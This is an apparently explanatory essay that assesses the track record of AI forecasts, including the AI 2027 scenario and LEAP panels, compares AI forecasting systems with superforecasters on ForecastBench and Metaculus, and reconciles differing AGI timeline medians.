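They gave each of 15 predictions a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The scenario also had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in June, but it didn't reach $500 billion until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

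Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The team instead calculated a result for each category, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and combined those to get between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. The team preferred this method because its members are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

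That is a sensible reason, but the choice moves the projected date of superintelligence by about a year. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 to match a 65% pace moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. An 84% pace would put it between about May 2027 and July 2028.

An error in the original forecast also complicates the grade. METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, which contained a mistake.

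The score for AI's effect on research is even harder to interpret. By early 2026 the team thought that AI had been helping researchers less at the start of 2025 than it had assumed when it wrote the scenario. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes coders 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.6 a year later, but then learns that the true figure was 1.1 at the start and has risen to 1.3. The speed-up has grown by two-thirds of the amount she predicted, but it hasn't grown at all compared with her original starting figure. An *AI 2027* author said in a discussion on Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from this kind of revision to the starting estimate. In another reply, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

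In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. They added newer data but also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. The scenario had done very badly on one of these, the SWE-bench forecast. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it is a poor way to judge the original forecast because it leaves out the early misses.

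By then the team's largest error was its forecast of public concern about AI. The team wondered whether it had chosen the wrong poll, since AI seemed much more prominent to its members than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so he trusted the poll more than their impression. Kokotajlo agreed that someone with no other evidence should do the same. Another objection was that public concern doesn't directly affect how quickly AI improves, so the team should have left it out of its estimate of pace.

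This exchange shows the main weakness of grading one's own forecast. Graders may have good reasons for choosing which measure to use, which predictions to keep and how to average them, but they know what result each choice will produce. The project publishes its individual predictions and verdicts, so outsiders can make different choices. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an outside check from July 2025, compared AI agents with the scenario's benchmark forecasts and found them behind on both SWE-bench and OSWorld. The scenario had predicted 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. AI passed that score by December, several months later than forecast.

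Assessments of the story itself depend even more on judgement. The team thinks most of it was on pace for 2025. The team had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. The scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the team sees no sign of this.

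Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the later scenario, praises it as remarkably accurate for something written before ChatGPT but lists three errors. American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's first success against people at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before Kokotajlo predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. The record is impressive, but people noticed this scenario because it turned out well. *AI 2027* is the fairer test because people read it before the results came in.

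Forecasts since then have erred in both directions. The team found that AI progress throughout 2025 was slower than in its scenario, and its members moved their forecasts later. In November 2026, METR's findings at Anthropic pointed to faster progress than they had expected. Zvi thinks many of the revisions that followed were months overdue.

### LEAP's first surprise

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, is too new to have a long record. Its clearest early result concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

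The test was very small, however. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, and that at the time of the survey the four best models had each solved one. Together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to what AI had already done. An expert who said 14% was expecting about two solved problems. Missing by three problems is still a bad error, but much weaker evidence about AI in general than "five years early" suggests.

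The panellists also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters had forecast at least 60% by 2030, so some of them expected rapid progress, which the median doesn't show. The institute plans to identify the most accurate panellists and look at what they believe about other subjects.

LEAP's experts have probably underestimated METR's time horizon as well. By May 2026, METR had already measured a time horizon nearly as long as the one they forecast for the end of the year, so they will be right only if there is almost no further progress by then.

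### When forecasters expected too much

The best-known overestimate comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Before the trial, economists predicted that AI would reduce the time needed by 39%, machine-learning researchers predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks predictions, cites this result as evidence against forecasts of large productivity gains.

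The trial tested tools from early 2025. METR's later study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which the AI Futures Project used in its August model, but METR considers that range too low. On the same scale, the original forecasts were about 1.3 times from the developers and about 1.6 times from the machine-learning researchers. The direction of the first result no longer holds, but the speed-up measured with better tools was still smaller than both groups had predicted for the older tools.

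A biology laboratory trial, published in 2026 by the research group Active Site, is relevant to Epoch AI's verdict about weapons. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to the steps needed to make a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the central sequence of tasks, which isn't a significant difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

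So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and its results don't show how much newer models would help. Still, the trial makes the weapons question harder to grade. The respondents who gave a 30% chance of a higher rating underestimated how likely OpenAI was to assign one, but some of them may have been right that that year's models wouldn't help a beginner much in practice.

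Predictions by famous people supply more overestimates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. It marks four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
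- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

Only one of the five forecasts came true, a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site's unnamed editors look for the most attention-grabbing forecasts, which are probably more extreme than most, so this success rate isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true.

People can also disagree about whether such loose claims came true. The AI Futures Project predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 and graded its prediction as fairly accurate, although a similar claim by Altman is marked wrong in the ledger. A forecast of a score on a named test leaves much less room for disagreement.

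*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fall far behind. The scorecard has a similar difficulty, because "on track" is a judgement about where a trend is heading, so the essay has no settled successes so far.

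### Which errors are likely to recur

Forecasters underestimated AI progress most when they lacked a strong focus on AI and were predicting test scores several years ahead. The XPT's superforecasters did worse than its experts, and Steinhardt found the same weakness among superforecasters in an earlier contest. LEAP's programming result also fits this pattern, although its error appeared within weeks. People who followed AI closely and predicted only one year ahead made smaller errors, with some forecasts too high and others too low.

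This is moderately good evidence that generalists expected too little of AI between 2021 and 2025, but weaker evidence about AI forecasts in general. The results come from a few years in which language models improved quickly, and one unexpected advance could explain many of them. Organisers also tend to choose tests that AI hasn't yet mastered but might soon. If AI progress slowed, the same habit of expecting little change would look like good judgement, as it did for hydrogen and carbon capture.

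No single adjustment would have corrected the forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory. Raising every forecast would have made those for revenue more accurate, but those for public concern and developers' speed less accurate. Customers spent almost twice as much as forecasters expected, so forecasters did not always overestimate how quickly society responds to AI. Public reaction can also come when predicted. The State of AI Report predicted an American backlash against data centres, and opposition to them did become a campaign issue. The report gave itself only partial credit because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results.

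A forecasting platform with a good overall record can still be wrong about AI in the same direction for years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million closed questions from four platforms. Across the whole sample, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found consistent over- or underestimates in some of the most consequential areas.

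A forecaster predicting a benchmark score for next year has good reason to start from the current trend and to require a specific argument before going far below it. If the score is five years away, she should leave more room for fast progress than the XPT's participants did. Past results are much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because no forecast of its arrival has yet been confirmed and the people who did well on shorter-term questions disagree about the date.

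## AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with skilled people on questions about the next few months. They took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But anyone can enter the cup, so winning it doesn't show that an AI system is as good as the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. ForecastBench and Metaculus's bot tournaments make stricter comparisons.

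### How an AI forecaster works

A language model knows almost nothing about events after its training data end, so a forecasting system has to look up the news. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at Bridgewater, the hedge fund. It answers yes-or-no questions in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to look up next.
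2. Each copy gives a probability and its reasons.
3. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten, such as different figures for how often similar events happen, and searches for facts that could settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that. Otherwise the system uses the average of the ten.
4. The system moves the result further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

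The last step, called Platt scaling, raises the odds to a power of about 1.73. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%. If the original forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, the adjustment makes it worse, so good research is still necessary.

The team measured each step on 498 questions from an early round of ForecastBench, using the Brier score (lower is better):

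| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.118 |
| Average of ten, with search | 0.114 |
| Ten forecasts and a supervisor | 0.113 |
| Full system, with Platt scaling | 0.108 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.111 |

The full system's lead over the superforecasters wasn't statistically significant. The lead also depended on a final adjustment to the system's forecasts, though the system stayed slightly ahead when the team applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts. A simpler supervisor, which read the ten forecasts and gave its own answer without searching, did worse than the plain average of those forecasts because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions.

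All of these events had already happened, so the team had to stop the system from finding out the results, which was difficult. In one case, the researchers asked a search service for a company's share price using nothing published after July 2024, but it returned the price from July 2025 because the web page had a live display. The team estimates that about 1.65% of search results gave away later information, and removing the suspicious ones barely changed the score. But another model that seemed to be the best had leaks affecting 57% of the questions. Metaculus (2026), in a review of research on AI forecasting, therefore doesn't accept such tests as proof that AI has matched superforecasters, and wants results on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

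### ForecastBench and the parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about future events. Each round has 250 market questions, from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and 250 dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

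AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

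The institute then converts this to the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. To do this, it adds back the market's average score across all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. For the superforecasters, this gives 0.0596. It then takes the square root, 0.244, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies the result by 100, which gives 75.6.

The market's average changes as more questions close, so the index changes too. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen by almost five points, although none of their forecasts had changed. Index figures from different dates therefore aren't comparable.

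In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

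A test that finds no difference between two forecasters doesn't prove they are equally good, because it may have too few questions to detect a difference. The institute acknowledges that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. "Likely parity" is a fair description of that evidence. The human side of the comparison is weaker, because it relies on one set of forecasts from two years earlier and on the difficulty adjustment being right.

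### Beating the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecast is due. A system could therefore do fairly well by copying that price. The institute's basic models, which have no search tools, scored about 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

In August, Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after he allowed for some entries looking good by luck. The closest to being significantly better were Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% confidence interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters, at −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016).

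Each of these results would count as beating the market if judged alone. Dominus thinks readers may judge them that way because other people had already singled out both entries. This reason is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its reference from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored well on many of the same questions.

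The test was also slightly harder than beating the price the systems were shown. It used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate and up to ten days newer than the one in the prompt. About a quarter of the 273 systems on the leaderboard beat the older price, though some of them were probably lucky.

These findings are consistent with the parity claim, since AI systems and superforecasters can be equally good and both be only slightly better than the market. But they limit what parity means for questions that have no market. Bridgewater's system offers some evidence that search can make up for a missing price. On 76 market questions, it scored 0.085 without seeing the price, better than the price's 0.096. On a harder set from busier markets, it did worse than the price, 0.126 to 0.111. A mixture of about one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price scored 0.106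 on that set, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price lacked.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published *Not So Fast* a week after the parity claim. The company objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while its own forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals, so working alone probably weakened the human baseline.

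A reader of an earlier institute post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that the comparison favours the humans. It sets one AI model against the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than a single member's forecast. That was a reasonable objection to tests of single models, but many of the leading systems now combine several forecasts too.

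Good Judgment also criticises the questions. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from the unusual political and business risks its clients ask about. It also suspects that leading systems may mostly repeat market prices. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

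The company cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market data. Superforecasters gave a 100% probability to a cut in September 2025, when the market's probability was in the low 90s, and the cut came. This is very little evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because a 92% forecast was also good, and the Brier scores differ by less than 0.01.

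A new comparison in which people and AI forecast at the same time would best answer most of these complaints. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run such comparisons since 2024 in a series now called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

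Metaculus chose the ten best bots using the other questions, so that a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two teams using its peer score, which is based on the log score. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

The bots averaged −1.25 against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. The spring gap could easily be due to chance, because the interval includes a small lead for the bots as well as a larger one for the Pros. If the Pros gave an 80% chance to an event that then happened, a score of −1.25 would be like having given it 79%. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03, which would be like having given the same event 65%.

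Nine of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros, perhaps because the Pros had already read one another's reasoning. But the bot team's accuracy began to fall once it had more than about ten members, because the extra bots were worse forecasters.

This is stronger evidence than ForecastBench's that AI is close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time and the humans could work together. It also makes Good Judgment's July argument out of date, since it cited Metaculus's earlier reports that Pros led "by a large margin". But 99 questions is a small sample, and a good result in one season doesn't establish a trend. Metaculus held another tournament in the summer, but no comparison with Pros seems to be available yet.

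### What automated forecasters could add

The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is cost. The start-up FutureSearch says its system makes a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, according to the Hindustan Times, while a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000. A ministry that wanted to know how each of five AI policies would affect 20 outcomes would need 100 conditional forecasts. These would cost a few hundred dollars from the AI system and possibly hundreds of thousands from people, even with a large bulk discount.

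Those 100 answers may not be any good. Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had found about a year earlier that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. Bridgewater's system doesn't handle conditional questions.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what the ministry's policy would cause. Governments may be most likely to pass strict AI laws after a serious accident, so another accident could be more likely in worlds with such a law, even if the law reduces the risk. An AI system could try to correct for this by making a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The institute's researchers are using the strategy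 game Freeciv to test whether AI systems can distinguish causation from correlation. In the game, the researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Automated forecasters could also work with confidential documents. An AI company can't post its internal research results on Metaculus, but it could give them to a system running on its own computers. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) advertises a small forecasting model that customers can run privately on a single chip. The claim in the title comes from the seller. Metaculus's review found that small models trained for forecasting had come close to the best general models but not matched them. Outsiders could not check a forecast based on secret evidence.

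Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and explanations from three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can at least compare the reasoning on public questions.

### Distant questions and questions about AI

The tests provide little evidence about whether an AI system can forecast the arrival of AGI. Metaculus's tournament questions closed within months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be scored on questions that take years to resolve. Researchers can't easily use old questions, because the answers are already in the training data of today's models. Asking a model to forecast as if it hadn't seen the answers works badly, according to a study that Metaculus cites.

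AI forecasters may also underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters have. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which he counts as a failure. The misses may share a single cause, but some experts he spoke to suspected that the usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly, doesn't suit AI.

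Developers often build that method into their systems. Metaculus tells its own bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is sensible advice for a tournament in which two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". But assuming slow change seems to have hurt superforecasters' AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament, so a bot could do very well overall and still repeat their mistake. The institute's researchers told Alexander that asking a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix this, because the system then raises every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow from that progress.

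Forecasts of AI forecasting show the same pattern. In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench reference in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later the institute announced likely parity. Parity falls short of beating the reference, and some of the superforecasters had warned that with so many systems tested, one would eventually pass by luck. Still, AI got close sooner than most of the panel seems to have expected.

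An AI system's date for AGI may also repeat existing forecasts. A system that searches the web will find Metaculus's median, LEAP's results and the AI Futures Project's model, and the ForecastBench results suggest that many systems rely heavily on any existing forecast they see. Its answer may be close to Metaculus's only because the system found that forecast. A better test would exclude published timelines from its searches and check whether it reaches a similar date from other evidence.

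## Comparing forecasts that disagree

The best-known AI timelines published in 2026 have medians from 2028 to 2050. Some of that range comes from people answering different questions rather than from disagreement. A reader can find out how much by matching the forecasts on one feature at a time and checking after each step how far apart the medians still are. The features to match are the milestone, the assumptions, the date of the answers, the people who gave them and the method used to combine them.

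| Forecasters | Milestone | Assumption | Median published in 2026 | Newest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder | Nobody slows development | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (April) | 2027 or earlier |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI" | None | October 2032 (July) | November 2030 (October) |
| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI | Science continues undisturbed | 2042 (answers from December 2024) | No newer figure |
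| LEAP experts | AGI in non-physical work | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 (April and May) | No newer figure |

The newest entry for Kokotajlo and Lifland is inferred from their November forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. An automated coder is an easier milestone, so they presumably expected it no later than that.

### Most likely year or median year

Forecast years can be compared directly only if they are the same kind of figure. Several news outlets overlooked this around the start of 2026, when they reported that an expert had pushed back the predicted date of humanity's destruction. They were covering the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates than the model behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists five articles, in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Washington Post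 and the Daily Mirror. Three implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Four compared the year the team had once thought most likely with the new model's output at median settings, which is a different kind of figure. Four also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default.

The most likely year in an AGI forecast usually comes before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. If she publishes her most likely year one year and her median the next, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back by two years even if her probabilities haven't changed.

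Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting the scenario in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, by roughly two and a half and three and a half years, but wrong about the starting point. The team accepts that it hadn't displayed its medians prominently, and has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the website's default. Putting a year in the scenario's title was likely to cause this confusion. Even the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues describes Kokotajlo as having moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, though his median was already 2028 that February and the end of 2029 by August.

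### Matching the milestones and assumptions

An automated coder only has to do one kind of work. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work, which is much closer to LEAP's definition of AGI. In April 2026, the project reported that its medians for this milestone had moved earlier by about a year and a half since January, which puts Kokotajlo's median at about mid-2029 and Lifland's at about mid-2033. Using this milestone for the comparison narrows Kokotajlo's 22-year gap with LEAP's experts by about one year and Lifland's 20-year gap by about three. The milestones still differ, because the best experts are a higher standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional, but LEAP also requires a system that customers can buy at a limited price.

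The same step also widens the gap between AI Impacts respondents and LEAP's experts. The respondents already expect HLMI, which is harder because it includes physical work, eight years sooner than LEAP's experts expect an easier milestone. They would presumably give a date before 2042 if the survey left physical work out. But the same respondents gave 2098 for full automation of labour, and using that answer would put them far later than LEAP's experts. Metaculus's question is the hardest to match, because nobody knows how long AI will take to get from passing its tests to doing every desk job.

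Removing the assumptions doesn't bring the dates together either. Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the LEAP experts' median moves from 2050 to 2057 or 2058. The AI Futures forecasts also move later once a reader allows for a slowdown, but probably by less. In August, Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who accepts those figures but sees a 25% chance that governments or companies delay the milestone beyond 2035 would lower the chances for those dates to 45% and 60%. Her median would then move from before 2030 to around September 2031. With these numbers, removing the assumptions widens the gap with LEAP by roughly five years.

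### Matching the dates, people and methods

The AI Impacts answers are from December 2024 and may need adjusting, but their age alone doesn't explain why they differ from Metaculus's forecast. In that month, Metaculus's median for the first general AI was January 2032, already ten years before the date forecast in the survey. Metaculus's median has since moved only 14 months earlier. If researchers' forecasts have moved by the same amount, they would now say about 2041. If they have kept up the pace of their previous two surveys, when the date moved five years earlier in 14 months, they would say about 2034. Nothing published so far shows which is closer.

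The AI Futures forecasters and LEAP gave their spring answers within six weeks of each other, so timing explains none of the gap between them. Timing matters much more for the newest forecasts. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He then moved his forecasts earlier because of METR's November report on Anthropic. LEAP's experts had answered the AGI question six months before that report. Some of them might have moved their forecasts too, so comparing November's dates with LEAP's could overstate the disagreement.

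Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. The AI Digest's respondents, mostly readers of its newsletter, expected high-level machine intelligence about 12 years earlier than AI Impacts respondents did at around the same time. Some of that difference could come from how the two surveys combined their answers, but much of it probably comes from recruitment. LEAP's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart. Matching people explains who holds which view but doesn't show who is right. A reader who compared only people who follow AI news closely would find more agreement because that comparison leaves out most of the people who disagree.

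Method can matter even more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart. The eight-year gap between the AI Impacts and LEAP forecasts is less than half as large, so it may not reflect any disagreement about AI. The AI Futures forecasters and LEAP's experts still differ by 17 to 21 years after matching the milestone, a gap at least as large as this wording effect. Neither group has been asked the other's question, so we don't know how much of that gap comes from method.

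The spread of the forecasts suggests that much of the disagreement is real. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 across all futures, while the Metaculus community gives its milestone a 75% chance by October 2036. Someone could hold both views only if they expected AI to pass Metaculus's tests many years before it could do most professional work.

The later dates may also reflect a pattern that Sarma and colleagues cite in old predictions, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. AI Impacts' 2042 was about 18 years away when researchers answered, and LEAP's 2050 was about 24. This is only a weak reason to discount those dates, because the pattern comes from limited data and AI Impacts' own 2016 survey gave 45 years.

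Even two people who share a model can disagree for reasons they can't fully explain. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the automated coder were two years apart. In the model, about 14 months of that gap came from their different estimates of the time horizon an automated coder would need. Outside the model, Lifland thought the biggest cause was "a pure vibes-level difference", according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. Kokotajlo's intuition was that progress in coding agents would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's was that it would take longer. A reader of the August update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that their AGI medians hadn't moved closer together over the years, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Three months later, both moved their forecasts for a superhuman researcher to 2027 in response to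 METR's measurement.

### What forecasters still disagree about

The RAND review, which language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, identifies three questions behind the remaining disagreement. One is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods. People who think so point out that models have improved predictably through several tenfold increases in computation and data. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models don't understand how the world works and can't plan. Some also doubt that these systems could invent the methods that would replace them. Developers may also use up the available high-quality human writing between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear whether AI-generated text can fully replace it.

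Forecasters who differ modestly on whether present methods are enough to reach AGI can have very different medians. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2036 if present methods are enough, and between 2050 and 2090 if they aren't, with every year in each range equally likely. One gives present methods a 60% chance of being enough, so her median is 2034. The other gives them 40%, so his median is 2056. A difference of 20 percentage points in one probability has moved the median by 22 years. Nobody has shown that this explains the gap between the AI Futures forecasters and LEAP's experts, but it is a reason to ask for the probabilities behind a median before calling two views incompatible.

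More benchmark results won't resolve the disagreement, because both sides expect scores to rise. Sarma and colleagues think the next generation of very large training runs would provide better evidence, if the resulting models can handle long tasks of a kind they haven't seen before.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. In one view, each generation of AI helps a little more than the last, and people see the effects before the next one arrives. In another, AI takes over most of the research inside a company and compresses years of progress into months. In a third, shortages of chips, data or new ideas hold progress back, so a decade or more could pass between automated research and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect a much shorter gap. According to the AI Futures Project, the most important input to this estimate is how quickly AI improves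 at choosing experiments. Replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's increases the time between an automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may have to automate more and more research just to keep progress from slowing. METR's November estimate is especially useful here because METR tried to measure both how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much work AI was doing. The estimate gives uncertain support to the view that the feedback has begun, but it doesn't show how far it will go.

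The remaining question is how quickly people and companies will adopt capable AI. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, and a study of Denmark found that language models had barely affected the labour market by early 2024. Yet ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help companies solve the problems that usually slow adoption.

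Adoption is crucial for forecasts of jobs and growth, but it should hardly affect the four dates. An automated coder could exist inside a single company, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption, and LEAP requires a product to be on sale, not to be used by everybody. The RAND review mistakenly describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

### When several sources agree

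Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation. They call these methods independent, and the strength of the signal depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose a forecast is twice as likely to move earlier if AGI is near as if it is far away. If four forecasts move earlier for unrelated reasons, the odds that AGI is near rise 16-fold, but if all four move because of the same event, the odds only double.

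The history of the forecasts suggests that they often react to the same events:

| Forecast | 2022 | Mid-2023 to January 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2029 | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2050 | 2038 | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2042 | January 2026 | December 2026 | October 2027 |
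| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 | Not asked |

All four forecasts moved earlier after 2022, three of them by more than a decade. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that period, and Lifland names GPT-4 as a probable reason for his change. In the next period, two forecasts moved earlier and two moved slightly later, which is some evidence of independent judgement. After that, the three forecasts with new values all moved later. The RAND review treats such reversals as occasional revisions by individuals, but the Metaculus community's median for the first general AI also moved later, from April 2030 in February 2025 to 2033 a year afterwards. Some of that shift could be due to time passing without the event.

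The models based on computation are the best candidates for independent evidence. Crox corrected Davidson's model using the growth of computation and algorithms, not impressions of chatbots. RAND's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. People have seen AI do more than they expected, and the resources behind it have grown faster than modellers expected. These are closer to two pieces of evidence than to a separate piece for every survey, market and model whose forecast changed.

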